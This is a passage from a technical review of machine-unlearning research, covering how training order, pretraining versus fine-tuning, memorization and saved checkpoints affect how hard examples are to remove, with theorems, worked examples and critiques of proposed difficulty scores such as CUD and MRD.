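$$x\cdot\Delta_t=(1+2\eta)^t\;x\cdot\Delta_0$$

With η = 0.05, the difference between the two predictions grows by 10% at every step. If it starts at 0.02, it reaches about 0.05 after 10 steps, 2.3 after 50 and 276 after 100. Weights that don't affect the prediction for the forgotten example stay the same, but predictions for similar inputs also diverge.

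The full theorem covers forget sets of any size and shows that the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on test data eventually exceeds a quantity that grows exponentially. Suppose both models must end within an average squared distance ε of the retrained model. Two models that meet this target are at most 4ε from each other, so once the distance between them exceeds 4ε, at least one has missed it.

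Gradient ascent on a squared error is unstable, which limits how far the theorem applies to careful unlearning. Each model's error on the forgotten example grows at the same exponential rate, so a long run would ruin both models even if they had started out identical. In the worked example, the gap between the models is still small after 10 steps. The language-model experiments matter because the models in them diverged within the first few updates.

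The argument also requires both models to have the same retrained model as their target. They do if the forget set is a whole training stage, because removing that stage leaves the same data in the same order. The language-model experiments meet this condition. If the forget set is only a few examples from dataset A, retraining in the two orders can produce different models, and each unlearned model could in principle match its own retrained model.

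Yu and colleagues limit their claim to forget-only methods without access to the training order. Training on retained data might make the two models more alike again, and a method with access to the order could use a different stopping point for each. Their experiments cover only fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a base model further on a much smaller dataset.

### Knowledge from pretraining

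Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but benchmarks such as TOFU test removing knowledge learned in fine-tuning. Three studies have compared the two and mostly found pretrained knowledge harder to remove.

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on 100 fictional people and then made it unlearn 50 of them. Separately, they made the model unlearn 20 celebrities that it had already learned well in pretraining. Accuracy on the people to be forgotten fell in both cases. The model's score on MMBench, a test of general image understanding, fell by at most about 10% after removal of the fictional people, but by more than 90% after removal of the celebrities. Kawakami and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining links a celebrity to many other people and things.

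The method may explain part of that difference. They report using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, for the fictional people but not for the celebrities. Changing all of a model's weights could do more damage no matter who is being removed. In another of their tests, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it updated the language model together with the layer that connects it to the image encoder, but to 48.8 when it updated the language model alone. Removing the fictional people in five batches of ten, instead of all at once, also destroyed nearly all of the model's general ability. Removing fine-tuned knowledge can therefore cause severe damage too.

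Chew, Lu and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026). They paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, and fine-tuned two image-and-text models on the invented material. They then ran NPO with identical settings on both kinds of knowledge, using LoRA throughout. Performance on the invented material collapsed within the first pass, while performance on the real material declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, because some removed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model.

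Slower removal can be overcome. In the same study, GradDiff cut LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about real concepts targeted for removal from 74.9% to 4.3%. But it also lowered accuracy on real concepts that should have stayed, from 72.3% to 48.5%.

Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the difference. They define the cost of removal as the drop in a score for other knowledge, relative to the model before any fine-tuning. For fine-tuned knowledge, the cost can be zero, because a developer can put the weights back to their values before fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, under their assumptions,

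$$\text{cost}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Here γ is how far the score on the target must fall, and K limits how quickly that score can change as the weights move. The constant μ measures how severely moving the weights harms other knowledge, and ε₀ limits how quickly other knowledge could improve. If ε₀ is zero, doubling γ quadruples the minimum harm to other knowledge.

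This result depends heavily on how it sets up the two cases. It assumes that every change to the weights harms other knowledge, which Chew and colleagues call a strong assumption and which already contains most of the conclusion. It also treats removing fine-tuned knowledge as harmless, which ignores everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. If a developer taught a model 40 invented landmarks and then restored the old weights to remove one, the model would lose the other 39 as well. The proposition mainly shows why it is useful to have a copy of the model from before it learned the target.

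### The same facts with and without fine-tuning

Borisiuk and colleagues compared the two stages on the same facts, using a benchmark called DUAL (DUET in one version of the paper). It contains 28,600 questions and answers drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, each labeled by popularity. They kept only questions that Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, could already answer. They then compared the original model with a version that had extra fine-tuning on all 28,600 facts.

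They then unlearned either the rarest or the most popular 5% of the facts about cities. The table shows the change in ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer.

| Facts and method | Original model, forget set | Original model, retained facts | Fine-tuned model, forget set | Fine-tuned model, retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, gradient ascent | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.64 | −0.06 |
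| Rare, GradDiff | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| Rare, NPO | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.56 | −0.05 |
| Popular, gradient ascent | +0.15 | −0.01 | −0.73 | −0.26 |
| Popular, GradDiff | +0.14 | +0.01 | −0.72 | −0.23 |
| Popular, NPO | +0.16 | +0.02 | −0.57 | −0.14 |

The clearest comparison comes from using GradDiff to remove rare facts. Scores on the forget set fell by 0.23 in both versions, but scores on retained facts fell by 0.09 in the original model and hardly at all in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned version also lost more of the popular facts, but its scores on retained facts fell considerably in that case. Borisiuk and colleagues found the same general pattern in Google's seven-billion-parameter Gemma model.

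In the original model, unlearning raised the scores on popular facts. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning signal acted as more training on familiar material. The scoring method may also have contributed. A model that hasn't been trained to give short answers might correctly place a city in France but do so in a longer sentence, which lowers its ROUGE-L score. If a few updates shorten its answers, the score can rise even if the facts stored in the model haven't changed. Fine-tuning on the questions raised the starting score for rare facts from 0.69 to 0.99. The original model could already answer these questions, so much of that increase may come from the form of the answers.

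The fine-tuned version had been trained on every fact more often and more recently than the original, but it forgot more. If extra exposure alone determined difficulty, it should have forgotten less. This is probably because fine-tuning tied the facts to a particular form of question, which unlearning then targeted. Krishnan and colleagues' small models could no longer answer questions but could still complete biographies. DUAL's main scores don't measure recall under other wordings, so the fine-tuned model may have kept more of the facts than its scores suggest.

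### How recent and pretrained knowledge can both be hard

The last dataset is slow to unlearn, yet fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove even though fine-tuning comes after pretraining. These findings seem to conflict, but they rest on different comparisons. Yu and colleagues moved one dataset among four positions and kept everything else the same, including the number of passes through it. Chew and colleagues compared real landmarks with invented ones, which differ in much more than timing.

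Suppose a model was trained on 100,000 pretraining documents about the Eiffel Tower and 20 fine-tuning examples about an invented monument, the Halden Arch. The Eiffel Tower could easily be harder to remove just because it appears more often and has more links to other knowledge. Another stage of fine-tuning, on cookery, might make the Halden Arch easier to remove, as the recency effect predicts, without changing which landmark is harder.

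In the studies of image models, the invented material was also learned last, so any recency effect should have made it slower to remove. It was still removed faster than the pretrained knowledge. The number of exposures and the links to other knowledge probably outweighed recency in those experiments, although none of them measured the two separately.

An experiment could separate them by inserting the same number of copies of the same invented facts at different points in pretraining and fine-tuning, then unlearning those facts. No published experiment appears to have done this, even within pretraining alone. The *Hubble* models that had passages inserted in different quarters of training would be a natural starting point, but the project ran its unlearning tests on a larger model that had seen the passages throughout training. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found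 that varied wording and the structure of the training data affect how training examples can later be removed, but it leaves pretraining to future work.

Such an experiment would need to control for passive forgetting. The model may retain so little of a passage from the first quarter of training that it already behaves like a model retrained without it. To test whether a passage that is still memorized is harder to remove if the model saw it early, researchers would have to include more copies of the early passages, until the finished model had memorized them as well as the late ones.

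### Using saved checkpoints

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use them for removal. Their method starts from a checkpoint with weights θ₀ that the developer saved before the model saw the forget set. Training this checkpoint on the forget set gives new weights θ₁, and the difference between the two estimates what the forget set does to a model. The developer then subtracts a multiple α of that difference from the finished model θ_D:

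$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta_D-\alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

This is task arithmetic starting from an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint that has not yet learned the forget set should give a better estimate of what the examples changed than the finished model. If retained data is available, the developer can also train the checkpoint on a sample of it and add a multiple of the resulting change.

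Rezaei and colleagues found that this often worked better than existing methods on three benchmarks whose forget sets came from fine-tuning or a late, additional round of pretraining. Checkpoints saved shortly before the model saw the forget set worked best, but some saved hundreds of billions of tokens earlier still helped. To choose a suitable checkpoint, the developer needs a record of when the model saw each example. The impossibility result of Yu and colleagues covers only methods that ignore the model's history, so it doesn't apply to this one.

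A developer can also remove late data exactly if they have a checkpoint from just before it first appeared, by repeating the rest of training without it. If the forget set first appeared 95% of the way through training, this means repeating about the last 5%. For an example from the first tenth of training, it means repeating at least 90%. The data that gradient ascent removes most slowly can therefore take the least compute to remove by partial retraining.

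## What does theory say about why some examples resist removal?

Saved checkpoints and retained data help with removal because they hold information that the finished model may have lost. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that for some common kinds of learner, no method can remove every example correctly without such information.

### Two training sets, one model

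Their simplest example is a learner that labels numbers as negative or positive using a threshold. It sets the threshold at the smallest positive training example and labels everything from there up as positive. Suppose one training set has positive examples at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. The learner returns 3 for both. Retraining without the 3 gives 5 for the first set and 8 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same input in both cases, the model "3" and the example 3, so it must give the same answer, or the same random mix of answers, which cannot match retraining for both sets.

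Removing the 9 is easy. Retraining returns 3 for either training set, so the method can leave the model alone.

The hard example is therefore the one that determines the solution, because training discarded the examples that would take its place. It is also the only memorized example. Its memorization score is 1, because a learner trained without the 3 puts the threshold above it and gets it wrong, while the other positive examples score 0. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing the most memorized images leaves a model furthest from the retrained one, but can't fully explain it, because most of their methods also trained on retained data.

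Copies cause the same problem. A training set with positive examples at 3, 3 and 9 also gives a threshold of 3, but removing one of the 3s should not change the threshold. To handle that removal correctly, the method would need information about whether a second copy exists.

Yu and colleagues' theorem about training order covers the reverse case, in which two different models should end up the same.

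### A lower bound on the error

Radić and colleagues generalize the example into a lower bound on ε, which measures how easily a judge can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. The bound applies whenever several datasets share a forget set and produce the same or nearly the same model, but retraining without that set gives models that are far apart.

The threshold learner is deterministic, so any difference between the method's output and the retrained model would make ε infinite. The definition therefore allows the method to add noise to its output, and adds the same kind of noise to the retrained model before comparing the two. The noise must usually change a model only slightly. Otherwise a method could pass by ignoring its input and returning a useless random model.

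Draw a region around each correct answer, such as everything within 1 of 5 and everything within 1 of 8. Let u be the highest chance that noise carries a retrained model out of its own region. The regions don't overlap, so a single distribution of unlearned models must miss at least one of them at least half of the time. The retrained model misses that region with probability u at most. With δ = 0, the definition of unlearning then requires ½ ≤ e^ε·u, which gives

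$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log\frac{1}{2u}$$

ε is at least 2.3 when u is 5% and at least 6.2 when u is 0.1%. More noise lowers the bound only by making the model less accurate. With k datasets instead of two, ε must also be at least log k + log(1 − u), so the guarantee weakens as the number of possible targets grows. The full theorem uses Rényi divergences, a broader family of measures of how far apart two distributions are.

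Datasets like these exist for many learners. Even the median, known for resisting extreme values, can depend heavily on a few examples. The lists 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 both have a median of 5, but removing two 5s from each changes the medians to 1 and 9. Similarly, many copies of a few examples can determine a learner's result until they are removed, after which a small number of other examples determine it. Radić and colleagues use this idea to construct hard cases for any learner that minimises its number of training errors, as long as a limited number of labelled examples can identify each rule it might choose.

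### Support vector machines

A hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Radić and colleagues study a version whose boundary passes through the origin. The learner returns the shortest vector w for which w·x is at least 1 on every positive example and at most −1 on every negative one.

Suppose two datasets share a positive example at (0.1, 0). The first also has a positive example at (0.1, 0.1) and a negative one at (−0.1, −0.1). The second has a positive example at (0.1, −0.1) and a negative one at (−0.1, 0.1). Both datasets give w = (10, 0), which the shared example alone determines. Without the shared example, the first dataset gives (5, 5) and the second gives (5, −5), so the correct boundaries after removal are at right angles to each other.

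The distance between those answers is 10. Moving every example ten times closer to the origin raises it to 100, and moving them closer still raises it without limit. So if a forget-only method adds noise of a fixed size, no finite ε can hold for every dataset, even when each request removes one example. The distance is unlimited partly because the classifier stores its solution as w, which gets longer as the gap narrows. If the learner returned only the direction of w, the distance would have a limit, but the two answers would still be at right angles.

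The same kind of classifier can also make removal easy. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study data in which every example is nearly at right angles to every other. In the extreme case of exact right angles and examples of length 1, the widest-gap solution is

$$w=\sum_i y_i x_i$$

where y_i is +1 or −1. Retraining without one example gives the same sum with that example's term missing. Gradient ascent on the example moves the weights in exactly that direction, so a single step of the right size reproduces the retrained classifier without any retained data. Melamed and colleagues prove an approximate version for examples that are nearly at right angles. Their result for two-layer networks is weaker. It shows that the unlearned network is close to a solution that approximately meets the widest-gap conditions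 on the retained data, but retraining might reach a different one.

The two results are compatible because the models retain different amounts of information. Under the theorem's conditions, every example adds its own term to the weights, whereas in the pair of datasets above, only the shared example affects them. Real data often looks more like that pair, since similar examples, such as two photographs of tabby cats, are far from orthogonal. Even random data meets the theorem's conditions only when the number of dimensions is much larger than the square of the number of examples.

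### What a model would have to store

If a forget-only method works for every request, the model must contain enough information to identify each retrained model. Radić and colleagues calculate how much information this requires for the threshold learner. Let N be the number of possible positions, n the number of training examples, and m the largest number of examples that a request can remove, with n at least 2m.

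They divide the N positions into n equal blocks and draw one example at random from each. The block that contains the smallest positive example is known in advance, so the threshold reveals only a position within that block, which takes log₂(N/n) bits. Requests can remove the smallest positive example, the smallest two, and so on up to m, and each time retraining returns the next one. The model must therefore identify m further positions, which takes about

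$$m\,\log_2\frac{N}{n}\ \text{bits}$$

With 1,024,000 positions and 1,000 examples, ordinary training keeps 10 bits of information about the data. Being able to remove up to 100 examples takes 1,000 bits, or about 980 if the method may return the wrong threshold 1% of the time. A single threshold can't hold that much information, so the learner would have to output more than the threshold.

The missing information can also be the number of similar examples, rather than something about a boundary. Ridge regression fits a weight to each input while penalising large weights. Suppose it predicts a label of +1 or −1 from an item's category, and a category has equal numbers of both labels. The category's weight is zero however many examples there are. With a penalty of 1, removing one +1 example should change the weight to −1/2 if the category had one example of each label, but only to −1/6 if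 it had three of each. The original model is the same in both cases, so the number of examples can't be recovered from it. All the +1 examples in the category are equally hard to remove.

The memory needed for removal depends on the learning rule as well as the task. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) describes another threshold learner, which uses binary search. It tries the middle position, counts the examples that threshold misclassifies, and moves to the middle of the left or right half until it finds a threshold with no errors. It stores the error count from every step. To remove examples, it subtracts their errors from the counts and returns the first threshold whose count is now zero. Removing examples can only remove errors, so retraining would follow the same path and perhaps stop sooner.

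With the same N and n, this method takes about 20 steps and 10 bits for each count, or roughly 200 bits in total, no matter how many examples someone removes. It needs so little memory because its thresholds come from a fixed sequence of midpoints, so removing an example never requires finding a replacement among the remaining ones. The method assumes that some threshold fits all the data perfectly.

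Some tasks have no such shortcut. If the rule must label exactly one position as positive, Ghazi and colleagues show that, for large enough datasets, the memory needed for exact unlearning grows in proportion to the number of positions. It grows this fast because examples can repeat. A negative example at position 7 rules that position out, and removing the example should make the position available again unless the data contains another copy. When no example occurs twice, the memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions.

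Ghazi and colleagues also propose moving the storage to the people who contribute the data. Each contributor keeps a small "ticket" with summaries of groups of other examples and returns it when requesting deletion. For threshold learning with 1,000 examples, a ticket needs about ten summaries, each no longer than a single position.

### Leaving the trained solution

Even when a method has the retained data, gradient updates may fail to move the model. Chang and Khanna study this with linear stability analysis, which determines whether a small displacement from a solution shrinks or grows under repeated updates. They treat each example's loss near the trained solution as a bowl with that solution at the bottom. They count unlearning as successful if the weights keep moving away from the bottom, and as failed if the weights return to it.

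In NegGrad+, forget examples push the weights away from the solution and retained examples pull them back. In one analysis, the outcome depends on coherence, the degree to which different examples' losses curve in the same directions. Close to the solution, examples with aligned curvature also have aligned gradients, so the examples within a coherent set push or pull the weights along the same directions. When coherence between the forget and retain sets is high, the push and the pull largely cancel.

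A case with one example in each set shows the effect. Let both losses have a curvature of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.3 on the forget example and 0.7 on the retained one. If both losses curve in the same direction, each update multiplies the displacement by

$$1-0.1\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.96$$

If the two losses curve in the same direction, less than 2% of the displacement remains after 100 updates. If they curve in perpendicular directions, the displacement along the forget example's direction grows by 3% with each update and is 19 times as large after 100, without affecting the retained example. A weight above 0.5 on the forget example would also move the model away in the aligned case, but it would raise the loss on both examples equally.

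Actual training uses random batches, which add movement of their own. Chang and Khanna prove that the weights leave the solution if

$$\eta\,\lambda\,(P+Q)\;\ge\;\sqrt2\,\sigma$$

$$P=n_f\,(1-\alpha)\sqrt{(n_r-B)/B}\qquad Q=n_r\,\alpha\sqrt{(n_f-B)/B}$$

Here λ is the largest curvature of a weighted average of the losses on the forget and retained sets, and σ is a coherence score calculated from pairs of one forget example and one retained example. η is the learning rate, α is the weight on the forget set, B is the batch size, and n_f and n_r are the sizes of the two sets. P reflects the random movement from batches of retained examples, and Q reflects the movement from batches of forget examples. Halving the coherence halves the curvature needed to escape, and smaller batches also make escape easier. In simulations with 50 examples in each set and artificial curvatures, the boundary between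 returning and escaping was close to the predicted one.

### What this implies for memorized data

Chang and Khanna connect coherence with memorization using artificial data in which every example combines a signal shared by its class with its own random noise. Noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a network that fits the noise should have low coherence and be easier to move away from its trained solution than one that relies on the shared signal. In a test with 50 examples, unlearning raised the forget loss most in the settings with low training error and high test error, a sign of memorization.

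The proof is weaker than that intuition. It divides an upper bound on one part of the coherence score by an upper bound on the other, which doesn't give a bound on the score. The figures for very noisy and nearly noise-free data also differ by at most a factor of two, apart from unspecified constants.

Like Chang and Khanna's CIFAR-10 experiment, the analysis has no retrained model to define a stopping point, so removal can be hard even when leaving the solution is easy. In the threshold example, it is easy to move away from 3 but hard to know whether to stop at 5 or 8.

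*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* uses a similar signal-and-noise model to study how the optimiser affects removal. In this model, a network's weights are the sum of their starting values, a term for the shared signal, and a noise term for each example. The noise terms hold what the network has memorized. Removing an example should mostly change its own noise term, but gradient ascent also weakens the shared signal, which the retained examples need.

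The study compares ordinary gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. In normal training, SAM limits how much noise a network memorizes. The study proves that during unlearning with NegGrad+, SAM still does this for the retained examples but not for the forget set, where it fits noise about as much as ordinary gradient descent does. SAM also learns the shared signal faster, so it needs less weight on the retained data.

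In the experiments, SAM better preserved accuracy on retained and test data, but ordinary gradient descent often reduced accuracy on the forget set further. The study concludes that overfitting, usually a fault, can help remove specific examples. Its method, Sharp MinMax, therefore splits the weights into two groups, using SAM to train one on retained data and deliberately overfitting the other to the forget set.

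On ImageNet, Sharp MinMax had a tug-of-war score of 0.867 on highly memorized images, compared with 0.790 for NegGrad+ using the same SAM variant. On the least memorized images, it scored lower than NegGrad+ (0.897 versus 0.922). The theory would predict this pattern if memorized examples have more noise of their own to remove. But some of the gain could be over-forgetting, which raises the study's version of the score.

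### From simple learners to large networks

The impossibility results assume that the method has no access to retained data. A developer with the training set can look up whether the next positive example is 5 or 8, and the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. Many of the methods that work best in experiments train on retained data, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them. It applies most directly to plain gradient ascent and to NPO without a retain loss, if the goal is to match retraining. It doesn't rule out weaker goals, such as making a model stop reciting a passage.

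The results also concern a single guarantee that must hold for every dataset and every permitted request. When a threshold learner is trained on 1,000 examples at different positions, at most one of them would change the threshold if deleted alone. A method that does nothing would therefore be right on nearly all random requests, even though no forget-only method can reliably handle a request to delete that one example. Sepahvand and colleagues avoid this worst-case approach by deriving a bound from each example's privacy loss.

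Large networks may also discard less than these learners do. A language model that can recite thousands of training passages stores far more about its data than a single threshold does, and some of that information could help identify the retrained model. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use it. Their bounds specify how much information a model needs but not its form, and they haven't calculated the bounds for modern architectures. So when gradient ascent fails on a large model, the theory doesn't yet show whether the information is missing or the method fails to use it.

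The stability analysis has different limits. It assumes that every training example's gradient is zero at the trained solution, which is reasonable for an image classifier that fits all its data but much less so for a language model that saw most documents only once or a few times. The bowl-shaped approximation also holds only near the solution, so the theory can predict that a model will start to move away but not where it will end up. Calculating the curvature for each example is impractical in very large models. Chang and Khanna also acknowledge that word-for-word memorization in language models may involve mechanisms outside their analysis.

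## Can difficulty be read from a trained model before anything is removed?

A developer who knew in advance which examples would be hard to remove could choose a method that suits them, or retrain the model if no method was likely to work. Sepahvand and colleagues estimate difficulty from signals recorded during training, but a developer who has only the finished model must estimate it from the model itself.

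### Six factors in image classifiers

Rizwan and colleagues, who removed images one at a time from small classifiers, tested six factors that earlier papers had assumed to affect difficulty.

| Factor | When a developer can measure it | Link with the outcome of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the model's performance | After unlearning | Strong for three of the four methods |
| Change in the model's weights | After unlearning | Mostly moderate to strong for the same three |
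| Number of unlearning passes | After unlearning | Weaker, and varies with the method |
| Result of a membership inference attack | After unlearning | Noisy, and absent for SCRUB |
| Distance to the decision boundary | Before unlearning | None |
| Similarity to other training images | Before unlearning | None |

The first four factors can confirm that an image was hard to remove, but only after the removal is finished. Rizwan and colleagues call them impractical for prediction.

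The other two factors were estimates of an image's distance from the decision boundary, and Rizwan and colleagues found that neither correlated with the outcome. A link seemed plausible because an image close to the boundary needs only a small change before the model labels it differently, so a small update to the model might also be enough. The researchers point out that methods based on moving the boundary have worked well in other studies, but mostly for removing whole classes.

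Rizwan and colleagues' outcome score averages the change over the whole test set, so severe damage to a few images similar to the removed example would barely affect it. The result for similarity therefore may not conflict with the evidence that unlearning damages an example's nearest neighbours.

### Comparing an example's circuit with two references

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* proposes circuit-guided unlearning difficulty (CUD), a score for how hard an individual example is to unlearn from a language model. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each word. The outputs of these components feed into later ones, and a circuit is the set of these connections that matters most for a particular answer.

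To find reference examples, the researchers first run GradDiff, an unlearning procedure, and search for one small group of examples whose loss ends high (easy to remove) and another whose loss stays low (hard to remove). They adapt this search from *Challenging Forgets* (2024), which looked for the forget sets hardest to remove. They repeat the search with five random seeds and keep only the examples that appear every time.

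Next, they extract circuits from the model before any unlearning. To estimate how much a connection matters, they compare the signal it carries for the real input with the signal for an altered input, or with no signal. They multiply the difference by how strongly the model's output responds to that signal, averaged over several steps between the two inputs. The result is a list of ones and zeros marking which connections belong to the circuit. They build one combined circuit for the easy group and one for the hard group.

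To score a new example z, they extract its circuit and measure its similarity to the easy reference, s_E, and to the hard reference, s_H:

$$\text{CUD}(z)=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

A score near 0 means easy and a score near 1 means hard. If an example's similarity is 0.5 to the easy reference and 0.8 to the hard one, its score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. The score is purely relative, so an example with a similarity of 0.1 to both references gets 0.5, as does one with a similarity of 0.9 to both.

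The researchers used the scores to build easy and hard forget sets from TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, and compared them with the benchmark's default set. Efficacy in the table is 100 minus the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, so higher is better.

| Removal efficacy | Default set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
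| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

On average, efficacy was 14.1 points lower on the hard set than on the default set, and 3.3 points higher on the easy one. Performance on retained data also fell slightly further after removal of the hard set, to 64.3, compared with 66.7 for the default set. When the researchers removed film preferences from language models that make recommendations, efficacy was about 20 points lower on hard sets and 5.5 to 6.9 points higher on easy ones.

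Neither text length nor topic explained the score. The score had almost no correlation with length (−0.02), and the most common words in easy and hard examples didn't suggest different topics.

The efficacy figures don't compare each set with a retrained model, though. Many TOFU answers repeat words from the question, so even a model that had never seen an author would produce some overlap with the correct answers, and more on some questions than others. This could explain part of the gap between the sets. The results also compare whole sets, so they show that the score can separate harder groups from easier ones, but not that it can rank individual examples.

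CUD depends partly on the unlearning algorithm, although the paper describes it as independent. A developer can score a new example without unlearning it, but must first run an unlearning procedure to find the references. When the researchers replaced GradDiff with UNDIAL in this search, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.76, which is high, but many examples could still change rank. The improvement on NPO and SimNPO is therefore better evidence than the result for GradDiff, because the search used GradDiff.

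### Early and late pathways

The circuits also suggest why some examples are harder to remove. Circuits for easy examples tended to contain connections near the model's input, while those for hard examples contained more connections in later layers or leading directly to the output. The percentages in the table are the share of circuits that contain each connection, and blocks are numbered from the input, starting at 0.

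| Connection | Easy examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input to block 0 | 72.0% | 53.3% |
| Block 2 to block 5 | 57.3% | 34.6% |
| Block 2 to block 6 | 46.6% | 22.6% |
| Block 6 to block 12 | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Block 9 to output | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| Block 10 to output | 37.3% | 45.3% |

More than half of the hard examples use the connection from the input to block 0, and most don't use the one from block 9 to the output. These connections have some of the largest differences, but there is still a lot of overlap.

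Easy examples also shared a few heavily used connections, while hard examples were spread over many less common connections. The researchers suggest that unlearning can remove an easy example by disrupting a few connections, but has to change many at once to remove a hard one. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only a correlation between the connections an example uses and how hard it is to remove. To test the explanation, researchers would need to change which connections a model uses for the same fact and measure whether the fact becomes harder to remove.

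Extracting circuits is also slow. Finding the references took about 14 minutes when the forget set was 2% of the data and 104 minutes when it was 20%. The researchers recommend CUD for analysing a forget set in advance, not for scoring all the retained data.

### Adding noise to the weights

In *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a score that needs no reference examples. They start from an analogy with mild brain injuries, which tend to disrupt recent memories more than long-established ones. They reason that a sentence should be hard to unlearn if small random changes to the model's weights hardly affect the probability the model assigns to it.

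Their score, Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD), is

$$\text{MRD}(x)=\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\;\right|$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, δ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution, and P_t is the log-probability of the t-th of the sentence's n tokens, given the tokens before it. E is the average over many draws of δ (200 in the main experiments). Despite the name, a low score means the sentence is hard to remove.

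To test the score, Feng and colleagues drew ten examples from TOFU and ten from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and unlearned them one by one with several methods. Examples with lower scores generally took more updates, and the order was similar across methods. This tests individual examples directly, which has not been done for CUD, but the sample is very small. They also counted a passage as removed once it was about as hard to extract as the average passage had been at the start, and did not compare the result with a retrained model.

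They then compared the scores of different kinds of TOFU questions and answers.

| Property of the example | Average MRD when the property is low | Average MRD when it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the text | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Frequency in the training data | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Probability before unlearning | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Number of rare words | 0.39 | 0.72 |

By this measure, simple and frequent text is harder to remove than complex text with rare words. But the formula adds up the changes over all tokens without dividing by the number of tokens, so longer text tends to score higher and look easier to remove. Feng and colleagues' example of a frequent fact has a 7-word answer ("Samir Khoury was born in Amman, Jordan"), while the answer in their infrequent example has 18 words. Length could therefore explain much of the pattern in the table.

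They write that text to which the model already assigns high probability has a lower score and so resists removal, but the row for probability shows that its average score is more than twice as high. The formula helps explain this because it divides by the log-probability, which is close to zero for a high-probability token, and so magnifies small changes. If noise lowers a token's probability from 99% to 98%, that token lowers the sum by about 1 before the final absolute value is taken. A fall from 13.5% to 11% lowers the sum by only about 0.1.

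Feng and colleagues also used the score to improve unlearning. Ordinary methods draw examples from the forget set at random, but theirs draws easy examples more often and periodically recalculates the scores. On TOFU, with the same number of updates, this raised the average score for completeness of removal by 1.12 percentage points and the average score for the model's other abilities by 2.72 points.

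Those averages cover four methods with very different results. General ability rose by 6.9 points with plain gradient ascent and 2.8 with NPO, but by less than one point with GradDiff or refusal training. Completeness rose by more than a point only with refusal training. The gains also don't show that the hard examples were removed, since the method trains on those less often.

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* compared CUD with MRD on TOFU, after reversing MRD so that a high value meant hard on both scales, and found a correlation of −0.27. Examples that were hard on one scale tended, if anything, to be easy on the other. The paper concludes that the two scores capture different kinds of difficulty. They have different origins, since the CUD references depend on the loss left after unlearning, while Feng and colleagues tested MRD against the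 number of updates. MRD's dependence on length probably adds to the disagreement. A developer who used both scores to find the hardest examples in a request would often get two different lists.

### Hardness as a property of the whole request

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, define hardness for a pair of datasets instead of a single example. Let g_f be the gradient of the average loss on the forget set, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises that loss fastest, and let g_r be the same for the retain set. Their measure is the dot product of the two:

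$$\kappa=g_r\cdot g_f$$

When κ is large and positive, the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that raises the loss on the forget set also raises it on the retained data. When κ is negative, training on the retained data alone raises the loss on the forget set.

Chen and colleagues ask what a single small step can achieve. Suppose that a step may have a length of at most R and must raise the forget loss by at least Q. Two thresholds divide the easy cases from the hard ones:

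$$\kappa_1=-\frac{Q\,\lVert g_r\rVert}{R}\qquad \kappa_2=\lVert g_r\rVert\sqrt{\lVert g_f\rVert^2-\frac{Q^2}{R^2}}$$

Below κ₁, ordinary training on the retained data is enough to meet the target. Between κ₁ and κ₂, the best step combines both gradients. Above κ₂, every step that meets the target harms performance on the retained data.

An example in which both gradients have length 1 and Q is half of R shows where the thresholds come from. A step raises the forget loss enough only if it is within 60 degrees of the forget gradient. It must also be at least 90 degrees from the retain gradient to avoid raising the retained loss. No step meets both conditions if the two gradients are less than 30 degrees apart, so κ₂ is the cosine of 30 degrees, about 0.87.

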